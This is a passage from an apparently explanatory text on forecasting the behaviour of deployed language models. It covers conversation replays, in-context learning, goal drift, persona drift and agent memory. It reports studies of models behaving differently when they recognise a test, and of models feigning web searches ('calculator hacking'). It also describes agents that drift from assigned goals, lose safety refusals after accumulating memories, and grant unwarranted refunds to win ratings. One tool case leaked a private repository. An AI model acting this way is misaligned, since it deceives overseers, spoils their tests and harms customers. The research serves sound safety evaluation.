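Conversations with the previous model are a good source of realistic inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. Researchers cut off an anonymised conversation after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another language model checks that reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The rate of each kind across the replayed conversations is the forecast, which the researchers test after release by running the same checks on real traffic.

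No economist could do anything like it. It amounts to rerunning last year with a different central bank and every household's situation unchanged.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 categories of misbehaviour before looking at the results. They compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among categories that both methods covered and whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

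A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, was harder to beat. The replays were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but had no overall advantage on the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. They did better where rates had changed a lot, coming closer in 8 of those 11 categories. Forecasts are most useful in such cases, though nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

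The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the test set-up and the real service. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a test set-up more easily than they can predict what people will ask next year.

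Knowing which model is in service helps less in forecasting misbehaviour than one might expect. Rates varied from week to week under a single model, and in the typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation came from OpenAI's changes to the system's instructions, and the rest may reflect what people were asking.

Replays are harder for agents, programs in which a model edits files, runs commands and visits websites, because the files and websites have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live versions would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had a second language model imitate the tools' replies, with access to the old conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a record of earlier tool calls. Another model then tried to pick the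 real run from a pair. It mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model lacked this information and 49.5 per cent when it had it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions then missed the true rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the method used OpenAI's recent private data.

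Replaying old conversations can't reveal failures that occur only in situations those conversations don't contain. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. They also say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, since people would then use the new model for things nobody had asked of the old one.

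### When the function responds to the test

Some real models behave differently when the context looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a milder version of Arvan's seemingly contrived function, whose honest behaviour lasts only as long as it is needed.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that the OpenAI model o3 sometimes remarked in its written reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of its alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. OpenAI's follow-up of March 2026, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, reports that such remarks rose from 2 per cent to about 21 per cent of samples in alignment tests during a stretch of training that was aimed purely at ability and included no alignment tests. More recent models showed a similar growth in reasoning about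 graders and oversight. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models that went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels in a few months.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, the previous model, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

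Models that recognise a test do not always look better in it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, so it made them look less safe than they were. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. When a model guessed correctly what the test was measuring, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting planted malicious instructions, it succeeded only 23 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of them. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six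 models is a small sample.

Premise 3 can therefore fail for behaviour without any change of weights, because testing changes c. Let p₁ be a model's failure rate when the context looks like a test and p₂ its rate when it doesn't. If a share w of real contexts happen to look like tests, the failure rate in use is

w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

Suppose, for illustration, that a model shows a given behaviour on 7 per cent of prompts that look like tests and 34 per cent of other prompts, and that 10 per cent of the prompts it receives in use look like tests. The rate in use is then about 31 per cent, more than four times what a tester would find using only prompts that look like tests. More tests of the same kind would only estimate the 7 per cent figure more precisely.

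Because the weights are frozen, a tester who suspects a particular cue can add or remove it and measure the effect, as peralice did, but she has to know what the cue is. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every conventional test as tests, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. Infobae reports that OpenAI says a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers think.

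Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of them as tests, close to the 5.4 per cent of real conversations that it mislabelled. But because they consist of ordinary use, they hardly ever include the failures that worry people most, such as help with a weapon or an attempt to escape control. To study those failures, testers have to invent scenarios, which models recognise as tests most easily.

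## What can a frozen model learn within one session?

A model's behaviour can change or improve during a session while its weights stay the same, because each turn adds material to its context. Researchers call this in-context learning. It drew wide attention with GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. A safety test often ends after one answer, whereas a customer's session can run to hundreds of turns and build up a much longer context.

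### How earlier text changes the processing of later text

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the context and revises these vectors in a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately, first multiplying it by a matrix of weights.

Attention takes three steps.

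1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, which gives each earlier token a score. The exponential formula that turns scores into sampling probabilities also turns these scores into shares. Scores of 4, 1 and 1, for example, become shares of 91, 4.5 and 4.5 per cent.
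3. It adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to their shares and adds the total to the current token's vector.

The three matrices are part of θ and never change during use, but the shares depend on the tokens, so the same weights move information differently in every context.

Given the prompt "blue 4, red 7, green 2, red", a model will probably continue with "7", though nothing in its training linked red to 7. Researchers traced this ability in small transformers to a pair of attention heads. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "7" records that it came after "red". When the network reaches the final "red", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, gives a high score to any token that came after an earlier "red". Here that token is "7", so the head raises the probability of "7" as the next token. Olsson and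 colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads account for much of in-context learning.

Copying "7" is a very simple kind of learning, and researchers disagreed about what happens in harder cases. Some compared in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that simplified transformers trained on small regression problems process their examples in a way that matches gradient descent steps. Others, including Xie and colleagues in 2022, described in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the examples only help the model identify which of the tasks it already knows the user wants. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the user wants French translations, and each example in the prompt is ten times likelier if they do. After three examples the odds are 1,000 to 99, a probability of about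 91 per cent.

The two accounts differ on whether a prompt can teach a model anything new. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels did little harm to performance, which suggests that the examples mostly prompt recall. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models begin to learn from switched labels. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews both results and contributes a theorem that holds whichever account is right.

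### A context as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues, at Google Research, asked whether a change of weights could replace a context. Take one token passing through one block. Let a be the vector that the attention layer produces for it without the context, a_c the vector it produces with the context, and W the matrix at the start of the feed-forward network. With the context present, the network computes W a_c. To get the same result without the context, it would need a different matrix, W + ΔW, such that

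(W + ΔW) a = W a_c

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = W(a_c − a)aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_c − a), the difference the context made. The matrix is the product of one column and one row, which mathematicians call rank 1. It changes what the block does to vectors in the direction of a and leaves vectors at right angles to a alone.

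In this example, two tokens, A and B, share a context. W is diag(1, 2), which leaves the first number in a vector unchanged and doubles the second. Semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| a, without the context | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| a_c, with the context | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| W(a_c − a) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| ΔW | [0 0; 2 0] | [0 1; 0 0] |
| W + ΔW | [1 0; 2 2] | [1 1; 0 2] |

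Each new matrix turns its own token's vector a into (1, 2), the same result W gives for (1, 1). But the updates differ, so token A's matrix turns token B's a into (0, 2) instead of (1, 2).

With only two tokens, a single compromise matrix works, [1 1; 2 2]. It fails for a third token whose vector is (1, 1) both with and without the context. The right answer for that token is (1, 2), but the matrix gives (2, 4). No other matrix is right for all three tokens, because a matrix's results for (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine its results for every other vector. So the context acts like a different set of weights for each token the network processes, rather than one slightly changed set for all of them.

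The theorem assumes that the block consists of a layer that can take in a context, followed by a network that begins by multiplying by W. It also assumes that a is not zero, since the formula divides by |a|². The formula above covers a single block without skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry a block's input past its layers. A more general version covers a stack of ordinary transformer blocks. It requires a non-zero a in every block, and it changes each block's bias, a constant vector added near the end of the block, as well as W.

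The theorem also holds for a network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from its context, so it cannot explain why context makes a trained model better at a task. Dherin and colleagues also show that one can write the updates as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that this is true of any series of additions. Their experiments, which used small transformers trained on regression problems, are more informative. In one, the implied updates reduced the error much as ordinary training on the same examples did. In another, a single fixed update fitted to as many as 100 tokens came close to reproducing the context's effect on tokens outside that set. Nobody knows how well a fixed update would work for a large language model in a long conversation.

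This result is relevant to the comparison with an economy. Lucas criticized the forecasters of the 1970s for treating b as a constant when it depended on the policy. A network's stored weights are constant, but it behaves as if its weights were W + ΔW, which depends on the context.

### How much a model can learn from its context

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use a structure that exists only in the prompt. They placed common, unrelated words on a grid and generated a long sequence by stepping at random from one word to a neighbouring one. A model that reads enough of the sequence could work out the grid's layout. In four open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, the internal vectors for neighbouring words moved closer together, which showed that the models had formed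 a map of the grid.

The models had trouble using their internal map. They could usually name a valid next word if the sequence appeared at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when it appeared in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, though their map was just as good. A harder test gave them examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two steps below", and a new word to apply it to. The models got about 40 per cent right on a four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

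Lepori and colleagues then tried GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out long reasoning before answering. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the study shows that finding a pattern in the context and using it are separate abilities.

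Models can also be slow to learn from correction. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, had one model attempt hard problems while a second model, which could see the solution, pointed out mistakes without revealing the answer. GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models improved over several rounds but still left many problems unsolved. In one exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash was accurately corrected twice on a differential equation and gave the same wrong answer each time, the last time without any reasoning.

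The Google DeepMind researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on such exchanges, using only mathematics problems and rewarding it for reaching the right answer within a set number of rounds. They compared it with the original model and with a version trained in the usual way on single attempts. All three then attempted other kinds of problem with a teacher's help. The table gives the percentage each solved.

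| | Original | Single-attempt training | Feedback training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The gains on two of the three are modest, but they show that a model's capacity to learn during a session depends on its weights. A developer can increase that capacity, and a tester can measure it as a fixed property of a snapshot. A model that learns more readily from its users is also harder to predict from its first answer. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the same training might encourage sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear.

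### Agents that lose track of their goal

A model's behaviour can change during a session even if nobody is trying to teach it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift, a gradual change away from what the developer intended, in simulated stock traders. The instructions gave each agent one goal, such as minimising its portfolio's carbon emissions. The agent then received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as maximising profit, but none ordered it to switch. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent spent on stocks that fit its assigned goal than it did in a run without pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2.

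All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue its goal and ignore everything else cut these scores sharply.

Drift was harder to prevent when agents had to switch tasks. In another set of runs, each agent first pursued profit as a temporary step, then had to detect that this phase was over and return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase, the more agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and its only lapse, after 64 steps (over 90,000 tokens), was that it did not sell quite all of the old ones.

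Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for why agents drift. One is that the instructions are far back in the context, in which case meaningless filler of the same length should cause as much drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated thousands of times, and the agents drifted much less. Another is that agents imitate what the transcript shows them doing, in which case examples of any odd behaviour should make drift more likely. When the agents' earlier replies were replaced with random strings, the agents did worse the more such replies there were. The researchers consider this only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

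Some models may also drift less because they keep reminding themselves of their real goal during the temporary phase. If so, a weaker model should do better when it takes over a stronger one's transcript. GPT-4o mini did drift less when it continued a transcript written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued a transcript written by GPT-4o mini, it made investment mistakes that it never made when continuing its own. But the individual differences were usually not statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained in both cases.

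A follow-up gives stronger evidence that the transcript matters. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the pressure test for 30 steps with seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted. The researchers then gave each model the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when starting from scratch, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift across the versions of the experiment.

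Some models also persisted with their past behaviour. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers edited the instructions to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch.

A shorter test would not have revealed which models were vulnerable to a bad transcript. Menon and colleagues gave each model instructions to maximise profit, followed immediately by a user's message asking for low emissions. Qwen3-235B followed its instructions more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models most easily swayed by a bad transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the non-reasoning Claude mostly obeyed the user, though they had drifted less than Qwen3-235B in several of the longer tests. The simulations are artificial, and each experiment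 had only ten runs. Preliminary results from a simulated emergency room also suggest that the effect of a bad transcript varies considerably with the setting.

### Long conversations

Conversation can move a chatbot away from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and averaged its internal vectors for each role. They subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers to get a direction, the Assistant Axis, which they could use to measure how close any answer is to the model's usual helpful manner.

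Another model then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed near their usual position in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. They gave harmful answers more often after moving away. In a separate test, the position of a model's first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the next question.

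Lu and colleagues also asked what moves a model along the axis. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that answer was from the previous one. A model's position therefore depends mainly on what the user has just written, and much less on its previous position. The two influences are hard to separate completely because the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far.

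Because the weights are frozen, the axis stays where it is, and an engineer can use it to hold the model in place. For a vector h inside the network, a unit vector v along the axis and a chosen floor τ, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 5 and the model's current position, h·v, is 3, the software adds 2v to raise it to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying this to several layers of the Qwen and Llama models cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that ask for a dangerous persona, with no loss of performance on four standard tests of ability.

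OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published after cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, acknowledged a related problem. It explained that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first speaks of suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards. The word "degrade" is a little misleading, since the weights don't change during the conversation. The safety training has less influence on the answers as the context grows.

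The August statement gave no figures for how often this happened. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. These are all the company's own measurements, and the 2026 announcement gives no starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many failures remain.

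### One function or a learner?

We can describe in two ways a model that behaves differently at turn 200 than at turn 1. On the fixed-function view, the model has not changed. Its next reply is a draw from f(θ, h), where θ is the frozen weights and h is the transcript so far, which grows with each reply and user message. On the learner view, we are predicting a system whose state depends on its history, as an employee's behaviour depends on what has happened to her at work.

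The fixed-function view predicts that a model will respond to a transcript in the same way whether it or somebody else wrote it. Menon and colleagues' experiment relies on this. Qwen3-235B took over GPT-4o mini's record and continued as though the record were its own, whereas a person who took over a colleague's accounts would know that she had not made the earlier trades. The view also predicts that deleting the transcript restores the original behaviour completely.

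If the learner view is right, a few facts about a session's history should be enough to forecast what the model does next, without the full transcript. Drift should grow with the number of bad examples in the context. An early accident should have lasting effects, so two sessions that begin identically may end very differently because of one chance lapse. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 1 per cent of steps until its first lapse, and on 50 per cent of steps after that. A tester who checks single steps from a clean start will measure 1 per cent. But over many 100-step sessions, about 63 per cent will include a lapse, and the agent will break the rule on about 19 per cent of all steps.

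These views are compatible because the transcript can serve as the learner's state. The choice between them depends on which is more useful for prediction. The fixed-function view is always true of a frozen model, but on its own it can't predict what the model will do with a transcript nobody has run, and nearly every long transcript is new. The learner view can be wrong, and the evidence for it is mixed. Arike and colleagues' results with random strings and Menon and colleagues' results with transplanted transcripts support it. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message matters most, which suggests that the effects of history fade quickly, at least for a model's character. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not learn from a lesson in its history when it repeated its wrong answer to the differential equation.

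The learner view seems more useful for agents on long tasks, because their own actions fill the transcript and they can imitate their earlier mistakes. A tester loses little by ignoring this view for a chatbot that answers short, unrelated questions.

Lucas's sellers also followed a fixed procedure and learned from experience, but they kept what they had learned the following year. A frozen model loses it when the session ends, unless the system saves notes or the developer trains the model on the conversation. Without either, studying the model in one session has no effect on the next customer. Within a session, though, a tester can influence what she is measuring. If she asks twenty questions about weapons in a row and the model refuses them all, it may imitate the refusals in its context and refuse the twenty-first more readily than it would for a customer who had been asking about chemistry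 homework. She can avoid this by starting a new session for each question, but then she won't see how the model behaves in a long one.

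## What does memory between sessions change?

A new session gives a tester a clean start only if the system keeps nothing from the old one. If the system has persistent memory, its behaviour next month depends partly on what happens this month, even though the weights θ stay frozen.

### How a note reaches the next session

A persistent memory usually consists of text files or a database outside the network. The system uses it in four steps.

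1. Write: during a session or just after it, the model produces a note, such as "This customer wants invoices as spreadsheets".
2. Store: software saves the note, often with a title and keywords, and may reject it or merge it with an older one.
3. Retrieve: in a later session, the model or the software searches the store for notes related to the new request.
4. Insert: the software copies those notes into the context, where the network processes them like any other text.

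If q is the user's request and r is any feedback that arrives afterwards, one round looks like this:

c = instructions + search(m, q) + q

y ~ f(θ, c)

m′ = update(m, c, y, r)

Because m′ replaces m, each round changes the input to later ones.

Suppose two shops install the same snapshot with empty memories. On the first day, a given question has the same distribution of answers in both. A month later, only one shop's assistant has a note that customers with late parcels calm down when offered a discount. A customer who complains in a new session may get a discount in that shop and an apology in the other. The two assistants share a network, but Premise 2, that everyone gets the same function every day, no longer holds for them.

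If an agent's notes count as part of its input, it still computes a fixed function. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that improves by rewriting its own stored instructions, formalizes this by including the agent's memory in its state along with its current task. The next step then depends only on the present state (the Markov property), which helps prove that the agent's learning converges. But predicting the agent's behavior requires its notes as well as its weights, and a test with an empty memory covers only one of its possible states.

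### What the assistants remember

According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, OpenAI shipped ChatGPT's first memory feature in April 2024. It mostly saved things when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a fact. OpenAI later added a background process called dreaming, which automatically combines information from many conversations. In June 2026 the company began releasing a new version, first to paying users in the United States. The new version summarizes what it has stored about the user, who can read and correct the summary.

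The new version also rewrites notes as time passes. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* gives OpenAI's example, in which "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. So m can change without any action by the user.

Anthropic's Claude has similar features. In August 2026, Anthropic connected the memory of its chatbot and Cowork, its tool for office work, and gave users more control over what Claude saves (Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*).

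Developers who build agents on Claude have had their own version of dreaming since May. Mint's *Claude can now 'dream' as Anthropic races to build ‘self improving’ AI* explains that the process reads a memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a reorganised store. The original stays unchanged, so developers can compare the two and discard the new one. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* notes that they can also let the changes take effect without review.

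Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the difficulty of choosing what to record before the next task is known. 杨 (2026) describes the company's experiments in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews. In one, Claude played the video game Pokémon Red and wrote down the wrong position for a building. Because of that note, it kept returning to the same trap in later play. A process called dreaming compared the note with the original log and corrected it, and Claude then got through.

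### Learning on a frozen model

Memory can make a frozen model much better at a job. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this with 97 banking tasks. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up the bank's rules in about 700 documents and changes records in a database. A program then checks whether the final records are right.

Each agent attempted every task four times, making 388 conversations per condition. All the agents could search the documents. Those with memory began with an empty store and wrote notes only after a conversation had ended, because a note written partway through might record a mistake the agent was confident about. Some learned only whether they had succeeded, while others also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table gives the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

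| | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Memory, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3 | not tested |
| Memory, shown the correct actions after a failure | 17.0 | 39.7 |
| Reading the other model's finished memory | 28.9 | 31.4 |

The gains came after the first attempt. Mistral Large with corrections solved 9 of the 97 tasks the first time, when its memory was empty, and 23 the fourth time. Without memory, its success rate stayed flat.

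The last row shows the results when the researchers froze each model's notes, after it had finished learning from corrections, and gave them to the other model. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, even compared with its own fourth attempt (23 of 97, or about 24 per cent). Sonnet 5 also gained from the notes of Mistral Large, a much weaker model, apparently because each had solved some tasks that the other had not. The same Mistral weights therefore succeeded 6.4 or 28.9 per cent of the time, depending on a file written by another company's model.

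A test that assumes a fixed system can miss this kind of learning altogether. The benchmark's strictest score counts a task only if the agent solves it on all four attempts, so an agent that fails once, learns the rule and then succeeds three times gets no credit. Mistral Large scored 3.1 per cent on this measure both without memory and with either kind of memory.

One objection is that the agents met the same tasks repeatedly and may have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the notes were general rules of the form "when this happens, do that", that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that another model could use the notes. This makes pure copying unlikely, but each task depended on the same rule in every attempt, and the experiment did not include new kinds of task. The feedback was always correct, whereas real customers are sometimes wrong. Each condition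 ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

*Memento-Skills* describes an agent that stores small packages of instructions and code, and rewrites a package when it leads to a wrong answer. The paper reports that rewriting raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with an agent that did not rewrite its packages.

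How much a system gains from memory also depends on the model that writes the notes. In the Pokémon experiments that 杨 describes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, many of them soon useless, and won one badge. The newer Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies and rules it had checked, and won four badges. Fable 5 is a stronger player in other ways, so the difference in badges doesn't measure the value of good notes alone.

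### When experience makes an agent less safe

Notes that help an agent with its work can also weaken the effect of its safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave a memory to an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight programming model. The agent spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and wrote down the strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with the strategies in its context. Its refusal rate was 99.4 per cent before the three rounds and 54.4 per cent afterwards, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

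Nobody had put anything harmful in the notes, and the weights were the same throughout. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without enough reflection. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9 per cent. Because they compared an agent with notes to one with none, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in refusals came from what the notes contained and how much from having a lot of programming text in the context, though the result is equally bad either way for a developer who tested the model without notes.

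Another 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In the medical case, reassurance had earned good ratings, and when a user said they had been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In customer service, agents offered refunds that nobody had requested. Seven leading models were tested, and in more than 60 per cent of cases models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose whatever had earned good ratings at the expense of the customer or the business. Without the record, none of the models did so in any case.

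The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the results show how models respond to a misleading record but not how often real work produces one. In a further experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own record over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers tested it on ten questions every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

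This resembles the failure of the Phillips curve. A company can use ratings to measure good service as long as good service is the usual way to get them. Once an agent learns from its ratings, it may find an easier way to get them, and ratings stop tracking service. A chatbot without memory could grant the same bad refund, but it would not carry the rating into its next session. The agent is also hard to forecast, because its first 50 rounds gave no sign of the sudden collapse. This was a single simulation with a few test questions, so the exact round of the collapse means little.

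### Notes that should make no difference

An agent's stored notes can affect its work on unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls, the structured requests through which a model operates other programs. In one of their 105 scenarios, the agent's memory records that the user skims novels. When the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a "quick" check of the data instead of a "comprehensive" one.

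The researchers counted how many important settings each model set to a worse value with memory than without it. With neutral personal memories, the eight models chose a worse value for 5 to 12 per cent of these settings. With memories of impatience, thrift or a taste for risk, they did so for 38 to 83 per cent.

These are worst cases by design, because a language model wrote each scenario and revised it up to four times to make GPT-5.2 fail as badly as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings, which made failure more likely. When the researchers gave each scenario memories written for another one, with no shared words, the effect shrank by 15 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59 per cent for GPT-5.4, but it stayed well above the neutral level.

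Some memory software makes matters worse by removing the context from a note, so that a remark about novels becomes a general preference for speed. Real tools also have vulnerable settings. Researchers scanned 6,062 public tools and flagged about 10 per cent. They then tried to cause errors in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, an agent made a medical system's private code repository public.

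Dabas and colleagues found that these memories moved Llama 3.3 70B's internal vectors in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or cheap. This fits Dherin and colleagues' result that a context acts like a change to the weights, although here nobody intended the change.

In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler effects on advice. They collected 422 questions about dilemmas in work, ethics, money and daily life for which three human readers agreed that the asker's identity made no difference. They then asked four models each question with and without a line of stored information, such as the user's age, occupation or disability.

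These questions have no right answer, so the researchers compared the models' reasoning with and without memory. Another model labelled each step with one of 11 kinds of value, such as avoiding harm or getting a task done. Suppose the labels are (harm, task, task) without memory and (feelings, task, task) with it. One of the three steps differs, so the score is 1/3. The full method also allows for steps that a model repeats or spreads over a longer answer.

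Every kind of personal information significantly changed the score in every model, while meaningless filler in the same place did not. By one of the team's two measures, the change was 0.75 to 0.98 times the standard deviation of the filler scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small model Qwen3-4B, and 0.35 to 0.49 times for the other two models. Mentions of being transgender or disabled tended to have the largest effect. The final answers usually still looked sensible, so a tester who read only those would probably notice nothing, although human raters found them less helpful. Fang and colleagues call the shifts risk signals and do not claim direct evidence of harm. A model's written steps may not show how it reached its answer.

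Models let irrelevant notes influence them, and they often fail to use relevant ones properly. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had every fact it needed in its context for 306 questions but got 36 wrong. Two judging models agreed that in 16 of those it had used an outdated version of a fact. On a harder set of conversations in which facts kept changing, the best existing method gave the current answer 20.5 per cent of the time with the same model, and the paper's own method did so 36.3 per cent of the time.

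### Undoing a change

If an agent's behaviour has drifted, its owner might try restoring the original instructions. Tallam (2026) tested in *Layered Mutability* whether this works when the agent has accumulated memories in the meantime.

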